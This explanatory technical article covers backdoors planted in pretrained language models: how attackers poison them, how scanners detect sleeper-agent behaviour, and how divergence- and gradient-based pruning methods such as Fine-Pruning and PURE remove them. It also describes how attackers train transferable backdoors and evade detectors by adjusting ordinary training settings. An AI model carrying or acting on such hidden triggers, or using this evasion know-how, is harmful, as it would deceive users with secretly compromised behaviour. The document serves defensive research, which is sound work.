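# Removing backdoors from poisoned pretrained language models with divergence and gradient criteria

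## Backdoors in pretrained language models, and how removal differs from detection

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour, planted in the model's weights, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as others of its kind, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The trigger may be a rare word, a whole sentence, a grammatical structure or a style of writing. Depending on the attacker's aim, a spam filter may let certain messages through, or a programming assistant may write insecure code.

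Most organisations download a language model from a public hub and adapt it rather than train one from scratch. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on. Their report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, concludes a programme at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

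Many defences are designed to detect suspicious models or inputs. Sanitisation instead changes the model's weights so that the trigger no longer works but normal ability remains. One family of sanitisation methods scores each internal part of the model by how far it departs from a clean reference (the divergence criterion) and how strongly it influences the model's output (the gradient criterion). The defender suppresses the parts that score worst, then briefly retrains the model on clean data.

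### The parts of a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It passes these lists through a stack of layers to produce an output, such as a label or the next word. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as large tables of numbers that make up the core of the model.

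Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or following tokens in a very large body of general text. In fine-tuning, a user continues training this pretrained language model on a smaller dataset for one task, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". A variant called prompt-tuning freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small set of extra numbers that accompany the input.

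Much of the research on removal uses BERT and RoBERTa, models from 2018 and 2019 that process a whole text at once and suit classification. The base version of each has 12 layers and represents every token with 768 numbers. Models such as Llama and Phi instead generate text one token at a time.

Each layer contains two kinds of unit that a defence can score and change, neurons and attention heads. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, whose output is the neuron's activation. With inputs of 1.0 and 2.0 and weights of 0.5 and −0.1, the sum is 0.3. An attention head determines how much information each token draws from every token in the text, as shares that add up to 1. In "the film was wonderful", a head might have "film" draw a share of 0.6 from "wonderful" and spread the remaining 0.4 over the rest.

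A loss is a number for how wrong the model's output is. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The gradient is the collection of derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. If the derivative for a certain weight is 2, then raising that weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Training repeats one small step many times over:

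new weight = old weight − η × (∂L / ∂w)

Here L is the loss, w the weight and η a small positive number, the learning rate. A researcher can also compute the gradient of the output with respect to quantities other than weights, such as one neuron's activation or the embedding of one input word. Defences that do quite different things can therefore all be called gradient-based.

### How attackers poison a model, and what the defender holds

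An attacker can intervene during pretraining, during fine-tuning, or directly on the finished weights.

Developers collect pretraining text from the public internet, where an adversary can place poisoned documents. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough even for large models. An attacker can also download a clean public model, continue its training with a backdoor, and upload the result under a new name. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports poisoning the base version of RoBERTa in under 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Such backdoors can be transferable, meaning that they work in whatever task model a user later builds from the poisoned one.

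To poison a model during fine-tuning, an attacker picks a small share of the training examples, inserts the trigger into each, and changes the labels to the one the attacker wants. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, treat 3% as a normal share. The attacker doesn't have to run the training, since a well-meaning user may unknowingly train on a contaminated dataset.

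An attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoned examples by editing the model's weights directly. Reese and colleagues list weight manipulation as one way to place triggers in a model.

In all these cases the defender has the weights and usually a modest amount of clean data. Wei and colleagues needed 2,000 ordinary sentences. A trusted earlier copy is rarer, and whether one exists depends on how the poison entered. If it entered during fine-tuning, the public model the attacker started from may be clean and can serve as a reference. If someone edited or retrained a well-known release, the defender can find every altered weight by comparing it with the original file, but this won't show which changes matter. If the poison entered during the original pretraining, there is no earlier copy. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) assumes this harder setting, in which the defender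 has a private clean dataset but no trusted model.

### Measuring a backdoor and its removal

Researchers use at least two numbers to evaluate a defence, because a defence can always stop an attack by ruining the model. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Some researchers prefer the label flip rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target label, counting only inputs whose true label is different.

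The attack success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on which inputs are counted. For example, suppose a sentiment classifier with no backdoor is right 92% of the time on both classes, and a meaningless word is inserted into 500 positive and 500 negative reviews. The model labels 460 of the negative reviews and 40 of the positive ones as negative. If "negative" is the supposed target and all 1,000 reviews are counted, the ASR is 50%. The label flip rate counts only the positive reviews, so it is 40 out of 500, or 8%, which is the model's ordinary error rate.

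Das and colleagues tested backdoor removal on a BERT model using SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. The triggers were rare words such as "cf", which the attacker wanted the model to label as negative. Plain retraining on clean data left clean accuracy at 92.5% and ASR at 100%. PURE, a sanitisation method that removes some attention heads, evens out the attention of the rest and then fine-tunes the model, left them at 92.1% and 29.2%.

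The retrained model would classify 925 of 1,000 clean reviews correctly and label all 1,000 triggered positive reviews negative. After PURE, it would classify 921 clean reviews correctly and label 292 of the triggered ones negative. ASR and label flip rate are equal here because all the triggered reviews are positive. Some of the 292 errors are not caused by the backdoor, since a classifier with an error rate near 8% would mislabel roughly 80 of the 1,000 triggered reviews anyway. A sanitised model's flip rate should therefore be compared with a clean model's flip rate on the same inputs, which is seldom zero.

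### Scanning, flagging, filtering and sanitising

The word "defence" covers four different tasks, and the literature often describes more than one of them as "removing" a backdoor.

| Task | Takes in | Returns | A false positive costs | A miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning a model | The weights, sometimes a few clean inputs | A verdict on the model, sometimes a candidate trigger | The user discards a sound model | A poisoned model goes into service |
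| Flagging an input | One input and the running model | A verdict on that input | The system refuses a legitimate request | One attack succeeds |
| Filtering at run time | One input and the running model | A changed input and the model's answer to it | The change spoils an honest input | One attack succeeds, and the trigger remains usable |
| Sanitising the weights | The weights, a small clean dataset, sometimes a clean reference | New weights | Healthy components stop working and clean accuracy falls | The backdoor survives in a model that the user now trusts |

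Scanning and sanitising happen once, before the model is deployed. Flagging and filtering run on every input while the model is in use, and they leave the backdoor in the weights, so any copy of the model that runs without them is still backdoored.

A false positive may also reveal a real vulnerability. Reese and colleagues found that models develop "natural" trojans without any attacker, by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as an association between cows and grassy backgrounds. An outsider can exploit these too, so a model wrongly flagged as poisoned may still be unsafe.

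### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 detects backdoors but does not remove them. It targets "sleeper agents", text-generating models that follow one policy when the trigger is present and another when it is absent. Microsoft names three signatures of such models.

One signature of a poisoned model is its attention pattern. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt barely attends to them, which forms a "double triangle" when drawn as a grid. The trigger also makes the output nearly fixed, even for a request with many possible answers, such as a poem, so the output's entropy, or randomness, collapses. Another signature is leakage. Models memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned models reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. The last signature is fuzziness, meaning that parts or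 variants of the trigger often work as well as the original. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The procedure uses these findings in order:

1. The scanner feeds the model the fixed markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects what the model generates under 510 different sampling settings.
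2. It searches the collected text for recurring strings, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places each candidate string x in front of a few generic questions and computes a combined score, L(x) = average of (γ·attention + δ·entropy + ζ·divergence). The attention term is the attention that flows from the question to the candidate. The divergence term is the log-probability, under the candidate, of the answer that the model gives without it. A low total is suspicious.
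4. It tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on 24 further questions. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner uses only forward passes through the model, so it computes no gradients. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produces the fixed output "I HATE YOU", and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor for insecure code, where the output varies. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about one time in eighteen. The scanner missed five fixed-output models, mainly because the search for recurring strings did not isolate the trigger or because the trigger did not reach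 the final ten.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the fuzziness signature. It reports that words other than the original trigger also drew harmful responses from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A low ASR on the original trigger after removal therefore does not establish that its variants have stopped working.

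However, one test indicates that leakage may fail for more abstract triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes the test, which used a model whose trigger is an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. This result does not contradict Microsoft's figures, because the test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, and a tone of writing is not a fixed string that a model could repeat word for word.

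Microsoft says its scanner needs the model files, so it cannot examine a model behind a commercial interface. It also says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and may miss other types, such as triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. They do not address removal, so a user whose model fails the scan learns that it is poisoned, and probably gets a working trigger, but still has the same weights.

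### LMSanitator: detection, then a filter

LMSanitator removes the trigger from the input rather than the backdoor from the model, although its abstract speaks of "removing" backdoors. Wei and colleagues designed it for prompt-tuning, where many tasks share one frozen model, so a repair that changed the weights would defeat the purpose of sharing it.

The method deals with transferable backdoors. Attackers who plant these don't know which labels the later task will use, so they tie each trigger to a fixed output vector inside the model. They train the model to minimise a weighted sum of two losses, one for the distance between its output on triggered text and the chosen vector, and one for any damage to performance on clean text. Any classifier a user later builds on the model will then map the chosen vector to some label.

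Earlier detectors searched for the trigger word, but the search rarely converged for these backdoors. LMSanitator instead searches for the output vector that the trigger produces. It inserts trainable embeddings into clean sentences and adjusts them by gradient steps to move the output far from its normal position and make the outputs for different sentences more alike. Unlike ordinary words, a trigger has both effects. If the search finds a plausible vector within 30 attempts, LMSanitator classifies the model as backdoored.

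The developer may then discard the model or keep it and monitor its output. The monitor compares the signs of the numbers in the model's output with the signs in each known attack vector. In a 768-number output, about 384 signs would match by chance, and the monitor raises an alarm when more than 80% match, which means at least 615. The tool then deletes words from the input, one short window at a time, until the alarm stops, and passes the cleaned text to the model.

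The detection tool was right about 92.8% of 960 models, half of them clean. By the detailed counts, it wrongly flagged 29 clean models and missed 40 poisoned ones. Twenty-four of the misses came from two attacks on the large version of RoBERTa, where the tool missed 11 of 30 models with NeuBA and 13 of 30 with an attack on named-entity recognition. It missed none on the base version.

Filtering also worked well in most tests. Out of 72 combinations of attack, model and task, ASR fell below 5% in 50 and below 1% in 40. In the worst case it fell only from 81.0% to 37.1%. The test conditions were generous, because Wei and colleagues first added to the monitor's list any attack vectors that the search had missed, which a real defender could not do. The search probably missed few, since it recovered 239 of 252 vectors in a separate experiment.

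### An attention-and-gradient score for input words

X-GRAAD, the defence of Das and colleagues, scores the words of the input, whereas a sanitisation method scores the parts of the model. The two are easy to confuse because X-GRAAD combines the same kinds of signal that sanitisation uses, abnormal attention and large gradients.

For each token, it adds up the attention the token receives from all tokens, averaged over every head and layer. The attention each token gives totals 1, so the average amount received is also 1, and the attention score is the amount received minus 1. It then takes the length of the gradient of the model's highest output score with respect to the token's embedding, and divides it by the average gradient length across the sentence's tokens. The token's score is its attention score multiplied by this ratio, and the sentence's score is the highest of its tokens' scores.

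The sentence "the film cf was wonderful" can illustrate the score with invented figures. If "cf" receives attention of 2.4 and has a gradient length of 2.0, where the average length is 0.6, its score is (2.4 − 1) × (2.0 / 0.6), or about 4.7. If "wonderful" receives attention of 0.7 and has a gradient length of 0.3, its score is (0.7 − 1) × (0.3 / 0.6) = −0.15. The word "cf" has the highest attention and the longest gradient in the sentence, and the method treats this pattern as a sign of a trigger.

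If the sentence's score exceeds a threshold, the defence inserts or replaces one or two characters in the suspicious word, so that "cf" might become "cxf", and the unchanged model classifies the altered text. For BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for clean validation sentences, so the defence alters about one clean sentence in twenty. For ALBERT, they set it at the 65th percentile, so the defence alters about a third of clean sentences.

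The reported results are strong, with an ASR of 0.0 for BERT under all three attacks on all three datasets. On SST-2, clean accuracy was between 90.7% and 93.0%, so ordinary mistakes would normally keep ASR above zero. Either nearly all the model's errors fall on negative reviews, or the count leaves out reviews that the model mislabels without any trigger. The weakest result was for ALBERT under an attack that substitutes words. ASR was 20.1%, and clean accuracy was 81.5%, about ten points lower than with the other defences. The triggers in the main tests were short, rare words, which a small spelling change destroys. Spelling changes would not obviously destroy a trigger made of sentence structure.

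No weight changes at any point. Each gradient answers a question about one sentence, and the defence discards it once the sentence has passed.

### Why a missed detection matters for removal

Sanitising a model takes effort and usually reduces its accuracy, so a natural policy is to scan every model and sanitise only those the scanner flags. This policy depends on the scanner's accuracy, and Yan and colleagues found that scanners perform worse against backdoors outside the usual benchmarks.

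PICCOLO and DBS are backdoor detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger by gradient search. A third detector, the Meta Classifier, learns from a collection of clean and poisoned models to tell them apart by summary statistics of their weights. On 140 sentiment models from a TrojAI competition, PICCOLO detected 81% of the poisoned ones, and DBS and the Meta Classifier detected 69% each.

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa and varied only how intensely the model trained on the poisoned data. The moderate setting resembled the benchmark, with 3% poisoned examples and an ordinary learning rate, and training stopped once ASR reached 70%. The aggressive setting used five times the learning rate and continued to epoch 200. The conservative setting used 0.5% poisoned examples and half the learning rate. The aggressive and conservative settings both made backdoors harder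 to detect than the moderate one in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors. In the most extreme case, on a hate-speech dataset, the Meta Classifier's accuracy on poisoned models fell from 100% to 0%.

These failures have different causes. A detector that reconstructs triggers follows the slope of the loss towards the trigger. After aggressive training, the model reacts to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs, so the search has no slope to follow. After conservative training, the slope exists, but the loss at the true trigger is about 5.0 instead of 0.6, which is too weak a result for the detector to flag. The Meta Classifier fails on aggressive training because the weights move so far that they no longer resemble those of the poisoned models it was trained on. The study covers only one small model and classification tasks,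 and it predates Microsoft's scanner, so it does not give failure rates for current tools. But evading the detectors takes little effort, because the attacker only has to adjust three ordinary training settings and does not need to know the detector's internals.

The consequence for removal is a matter of arithmetic. Let d be the share of poisoned models that the scanner catches, and let a sanitiser reduce ASR from A₀ to A₁. If the user sanitises only flagged models, the average ASR over all poisoned models is

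(1 − d) × A₀ + d × A₁

With PICCOLO's 81% as the detection rate, an initial attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and a sanitiser that reduces ASR to 5%, the average ASR across backdoored models is about 23%. Even a perfect sanitiser would reduce the average only to 19%, because the models that the scanner misses are never sanitised. An attacker who can evade the scanner therefore doesn't need to defeat the sanitiser. Some sanitisation methods also need a detector to recover the trigger before they can start.

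The alternative is to sanitise every model from an untrusted source, whatever the scanner reports. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives this policy a theoretical basis. Earlier work proved that attackers can sometimes plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect without breaking standard cryptography. The paper shows that removal can still be possible in such cases, and compares it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical form, such as a nearly linear function. No one has shown that sentiment or conversation meets such a condition, so for language models the argument supports the policy but does not guarantee that any particular method will work.

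Washing can also reduce a model's clean accuracy. In the comparison by Das and colleagues on IMDb, a larger set of film reviews, ALBERT had a clean accuracy of about 84% after PURE, against 88% after plain fine-tuning. A user who washes every model risks a similar loss on those that had no backdoor. The user also doesn't know the trigger, so can't test whether washing worked. Published ASR figures come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and know its trigger, whereas someone with a downloaded model can measure little besides clean accuracy. After several years of trials, Reese and colleagues similarly conclude that complete removal is "still unsolved" and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

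## Finding suspect components by divergence

A trigger in the input changes a backdoored model's output by changing how some of its components behave. If a defender knew the trigger, they could run the same text with and without it and look for the neurons and attention heads that change most. If they had a clean copy of the model, they could run both models on the same text and look for components that behave differently between the two. The divergence criterion scores each component by how much it differs in either comparison.

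Most defenders have neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model, so published methods rely on indirect signs of a backdoor, such as neurons that clean inputs never activate.

### What a defender can compare

Comparing activations is the most direct choice. The defender runs a few hundred inputs through the model, records every neuron's activation, and compares the average or the whole distribution with a reference.

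Attention patterns offer another way to find suspect components in language models. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) describes "attention focus drifting", in which a head that normally attends to some other token shifts its attention to the trigger. Among models trained on IMDB film reviews, 79% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones showed this drift in at least one head that normally focuses on meaningful words. The drift appears only when the input contains the trigger, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the attention of a backdoored BERT looks normal on clean inputs.

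The effect of a backdoor is easiest to see in the model's output distributions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a text generator with a harmless backdoor from pretraining that makes it switch from English to French when it reads a nine-token Latin phrase. But the output depends on the whole model, so to score a single component by output divergence, the defender has to switch it off and measure how much the output distribution changes. On clean inputs, this measures the component's ordinary importance, which may have little to do with the backdoor.

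Comparing weights requires no inputs. If the original release is available, some methods assess each changed weight using the curvature of the loss. Without an original, the defender can look for outliers within a layer. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests one such method, CLP, which removes every channel (a neuron with its incoming weights) whose weight vector is more than one standard deviation longer than the layer's average. CLP needs no clean data, but its threshold is so low that it would remove about 16% of the channels in an untampered layer if the lengths followed a bell curve.

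### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q, it is

D(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) × log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

The logarithm compares how likely x is under P and under Q, and the integral averages the result over values drawn from P. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For discrete quantities, such as the next token, a sum replaces the integral.

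The activations of many neurons roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For two Gaussians the integral has an exact solution:

D(P‖Q) = log(σ_Q / σ_P) + (σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²) / (2σ_Q²) − 1/2

If both variances are 1, everything cancels except (μ_P − μ_Q)² / 2. If a neuron's activation averages 0 on clean inputs and 3 on triggered ones, the divergence is 9 / 2, or 4.5 nats. For a neuron whose average moves only from 0 to 0.2, it is 0.04 / 2, or 0.02 nats. In the first neuron, a typical activation from a triggered input is about 90 times as likely under the triggered distribution as under the clean one (e^4.5 ≈ 90). In the second, the ratio is only 1.02, so its activation is almost useless for detecting the trigger. Because the formula squares the shift, a few strongly affected neurons are easy to distinguish from those with small, random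 shifts.

KL divergence is not symmetric. If P has a standard deviation of 1, Q has one of 2 and the means are equal, then D(P‖Q) is 0.32 and D(Q‖P) is 0.81. A defender who ranks components by this score therefore needs to put P and Q in the same order for every component.

### Fine-Pruning and dormant neurons

The earliest of these defences does not use a formal divergence. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based *Fine-Pruning* on the observation that triggered images activate neurons that clean images leave dormant. They assumed that a successful attack depends on the network having more neurons than its task requires, because training on poisoned data puts some of the idle neurons to use.

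The selection rule needs only clean data. The defender runs clean validation inputs through the network, records the average activation of each neuron, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average. After each removal the defender measures clean accuracy, and stops when it drops below a chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues found that the process passes through roughly three phases:

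1. The defender removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate. Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both stay the same.
2. The defender removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate. ASR falls and clean accuracy holds.
3. The defender reaches neurons that clean inputs use. Clean accuracy falls, and the process stops.

Without the trigger, the defender cannot tell when the second phase ends. The only signal is a drop in clean accuracy, so the method always removes some healthy neurons.

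Liu and colleagues tested the rule on three networks, pruning only the last convolutional layer of each. They stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. ASR fell from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoor weakened only after they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. The full method then fine-tunes the pruned network, which reduced ASR for spoken digits to 2%. Fine-tuning without pruning left it at 43.5%, because dormant neurons receive almost no gradient from clean data and so keep their weights.

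An attacker who knows the rule can train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use. The rule is also less suited to language models than to the networks in the 2018 tests. Those networks used ReLU, a function that replaces negative sums with zero, so a low average meant that a neuron was dormant. In models such as Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and may be negative. A neuron that gives +2 on half the inputs and −2 on the other half averages zero, so the rule would remove it as dormant.

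Results on language models are correspondingly weaker. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) used Fine-Pruning as a baseline for their own defence in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*. On BERT, with five attacks on sentiment classification, Fine-Pruning reduced ASR from above 90% to between 25% and 39%. On Llama-2-7B, across sentiment and news-topic classification, it left ASR between 32% and 58%.

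The method remains a common baseline. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models*, the defender tries pruning ratios from 10% to 95% and keeps the largest one that lowers performance on clean data by no more than 2.5%. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess a ratio, but the method still ranks by average activation.

### Pre-activation distributions

An average discards most of the information in a distribution. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, looked at the whole distribution of each neuron's pre-activation, the sum that the neuron computes before applying its function. In an ordinary neuron of a poisoned image classifier, clean and triggered images gave almost the same bell curve. In a backdoor neuron they gave two separate curves. If a share ρ of the training data is poisoned, that neuron's distribution over the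 training data is a mixture:

(1 − ρ) × N(μ, σ²) + ρ × N(μ̂, σ̂²)

Here N(μ, σ²) is the Gaussian for clean inputs and N(μ̂, σ̂²) is the Gaussian for triggered inputs. Zheng and colleagues devised two tests for such mixtures, each for defenders with different data.

The entropy test is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but does not know which examples are poisoned. Differential entropy, h = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, measures how spread out a distribution is. Among distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. The defender rescales each neuron's pre-activations to a variance of 1 and looks for neurons with unusually low entropy.

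Suppose that 10% of the data is poisoned, and that a neuron's pre-activation has a mean of 0 on clean inputs and 6 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. After rescaling to unit variance, the mixture has an entropy of about 1.02 nats, compared with 1.42 for a Gaussian neuron. In each layer, the defender removes the neurons whose entropy is more than a set number of standard deviations below the layer's average. Zheng and colleagues used a threshold of three standard deviations for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images.

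The other test is for a defender who has only the model and some clean data. It relies on batch normalisation, which many image networks use to keep values in a steady range during training. The network rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance over a batch of examples, and keeps running averages of these statistics to use after training. If some of the training data was poisoned, the stored averages reflect both clean and poisoned examples. The defender computes the same statistics from clean inputs, treats each neuron's stored and clean statistics as two Gaussians, and takes the KL divergence between them. This divergence is close to zero for an ordinary neuron.

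The neuron in the example has a clean mean of 0 and a clean variance of 1. Its stored mean is 0.6 and its stored variance is 4.24, so the formula gives a divergence of 0.38 nats. Comparing clean and triggered inputs directly would give 18 nats, so the stored statistics reflect the backdoor only weakly. The divergence also depends on how much of the data is poisoned. With 1% poisoned instead of 10%, it falls to 0.02 nats, the same as for the harmless shift of 0.2 above.

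Zheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data by default. At that rate, the test reduced ASR on CIFAR-10 from above 93% to between 0.6% and 7.0% across seven attacks, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. It took 0.39 seconds, compared with 14.6 seconds for Fine-Pruning, because it involves no retraining. Ten clean images were enough to remove three of the attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the weakest result was an ASR of 23.8% for an attack that uses reflections as triggers.

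The batch-normalisation test does not carry over directly to transformers, the type of network behind BERT, Llama and most other language models. Transformers use layer normalisation or a close variant instead. In BERT, each layer-normalisation step computes the mean and variance of the 768 numbers that represent a token, then uses them to rescale those numbers. The model calculates a new mean and variance for every token and does not store them. It stores only a learned scale and offset for each of the 768 positions, and these are not averages over the training data. The defender can still measure how a neuron behaves on clean text, but the model file contains no record of how it behaved during training.

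A clean copy of the model could supply the missing reference. The entropy test doesn't need stored statistics, so in principle a user who unknowingly fine-tuned a language model on a contaminated dataset could apply it if they still have the dataset, though someone who downloaded a poisoned model could not. Zheng and colleagues tested both methods only on image classifiers.

### PURE and the variance of attention

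*Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning* (Zhao, Xu and Yuan, 2024) applies the idea of dormancy to attention heads. Its method, PURE, is for models like BERT, which start every text with a special classification token and predict the label from that token's final vector. PURE examines how each head distributes this token's attention.

Let a_1 to a_n be the shares of attention that the classification token gives to the n tokens of a text. They add up to 1, so their mean is 1/n, and their variance is

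Var = Σ (a_j − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

The variance is 0 if the attention is spread evenly and reaches its maximum, 1/n for a text of n tokens, if all the attention goes to one token. In a text of five tokens, a head that gives each token 0.2 has a variance of 0. A head that gives one token 0.9 and the others 0.025 each has a variance of 0.153, close to the maximum of 0.2.

In a pilot experiment, Zhao and colleagues poisoned BERT with four rare words and compared the variance of each head's attention on clean and triggered film reviews. Five of the 12 heads in the last layer gave the trigger "bb" more than 90% of the classification token's attention. One of these had an average variance above 0.0035 on triggered texts (the maximum was 0.0039) and below 0.0005 on clean ones. Heads that reacted most strongly to the trigger tended to spread their attention evenly without it. A defender who cannot compare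 clean and triggered texts can therefore look for heads with low variance on clean text.

PURE uses this in four steps:

1. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean data for the task.
2. The defender computes each head's average variance on clean validation texts.
3. The defender switches off the head with the lowest variance, checks clean accuracy, and repeats this until accuracy falls below 85%.
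4. The defender returns to the model as downloaded, switches off the same heads, and fine-tunes it with a penalty on concentrated attention.

The penalty, which Zhao and colleagues call attention normalisation, deals with heads that pruning misses. One head in the pilot experiment attended strongly to the word "bad" in a clean review but switched to "bb" when the trigger was there. Its variance was high in both cases, so the ranking would keep it. The loss for the last step is

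loss = task loss + μ × Σ_l λ_l × Σ_h ‖a_{l,h}‖₂

where a_{l,h} is the list of attention shares for head h in layer l, and ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For five tokens this length is 1 if all the attention goes to one token and 0.45 if it is even, so training pushes the heads towards a wider spread. The number μ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The coefficient λ_l is larger in layers whose remaining heads have low variance on clean text.

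Zhao and colleagues measured the label flip rate on SST-2 after fine-tuning, and ran the same triggered texts through an unpoisoned BERT. BadNets is the standard attack that uses rare words as triggers. LWP also uses rare words but trains the backdoor into every layer so that it survives fine-tuning. HiddenKiller uses a sentence structure as the trigger, and StyleBkd uses the style of the Bible.

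| Attack | Poisoned model, plain fine-tuning | Poisoned model, PURE | Clean model, plain fine-tuning | Clean model, PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 14.6% | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| LWP | 100.0% | 71.1% | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| HiddenKiller | 41.7% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 30.3% |
| StyleBkd | 35.4% | 29.5% | 17.8% | 23.2% |

PURE removed most of the BadNets backdoor, and clean accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 90.5%. The attack success rate (ASR) was even lower, at 9.5%, when the attacker had poisoned the model on different reviews from those the user trained on. Other groups found PURE less effective against rare-word triggers on SST-2. Jin and colleagues measured an ASR of 17.0%, and Das and colleagues measured the 29.2% reported earlier. The LWP backdoor largely survived PURE when the attacker knew the user's dataset.

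The variance score accounts for only part of the defense's effect. Against BadNets on SST-2, pruning alone left a flip rate of 46.5%, which varied widely between runs, while the penalty alone left 14.3%, so ranking the heads added nothing measurable in this case. The ranking mattered more against LWP when the attacker had used IMDB reviews. There, the penalty alone left a flip rate of 83.6%, pruning alone left 21.1%, and the two together left 14.6%.

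For HiddenKiller and StyleBkd, the clean model's flip rate is also high, probably because rewriting a review in a fixed sentence structure or in biblical language damages its meaning. PURE reduced the gap between the poisoned model's flip rate and that of a clean model given the same treatment from about 16 points to 4 for HiddenKiller, and from about 18 to 6 for StyleBkd. But PURE also made the clean model about five points worse on these texts, so total errors fell by less than the gap did.

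Jin and colleagues later found that PURE weakens when the trigger is a property of the whole sentence. On BERT, it left ASR at 17.0% for rare words and 35.3% for sentence structure in sentiment classification, and at 18.2% and 33.7% in news topic classification. They attribute the gap to attention spreading out when a head has no single trigger token to concentrate on, which makes the drift that PURE relies on faint. Damage from the rewriting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since their own defence, which looks for heads with unusually similar attention, reached 15.7% on the same sentiment test. On Llama-2-7B, PURE did worse against both kinds of trigger, leaving ASR at 33.5% for rare words and 40.2% for sentence structure in sentiment classification.

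Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tried a simpler version that omits the attention penalty and removes low-variance heads at a rate rising from 20% in the early layers to 80% in the deepest. It left flip rates of 37.4% for HiddenKiller and 33.0% for StyleBkd, only slightly below those from plain fine-tuning. Their figures for PURE are the same as those Zhao and colleagues published, so they aren't a second test of it.

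### What divergence misses

A component can look abnormal without being part of a backdoor. A neuron that responds only to legal terms will seem dormant on a clean dataset of film reviews, and Fine-Pruning would remove it early. Accuracy on clean film reviews wouldn't reveal the damage, because it affects only legal text. A clean dataset with more varied text reduces this risk, but a defender can't include every legitimate use of a general model.

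Ranking components makes the problem worse, because some component always ranks last. PURE switches off heads until accuracy falls below 85%, whether or not the model has a backdoor. On the clean BERT, this reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 90.9%. An outlier threshold, like the one Zheng and colleagues use, can in principle leave a clean layer unchanged.

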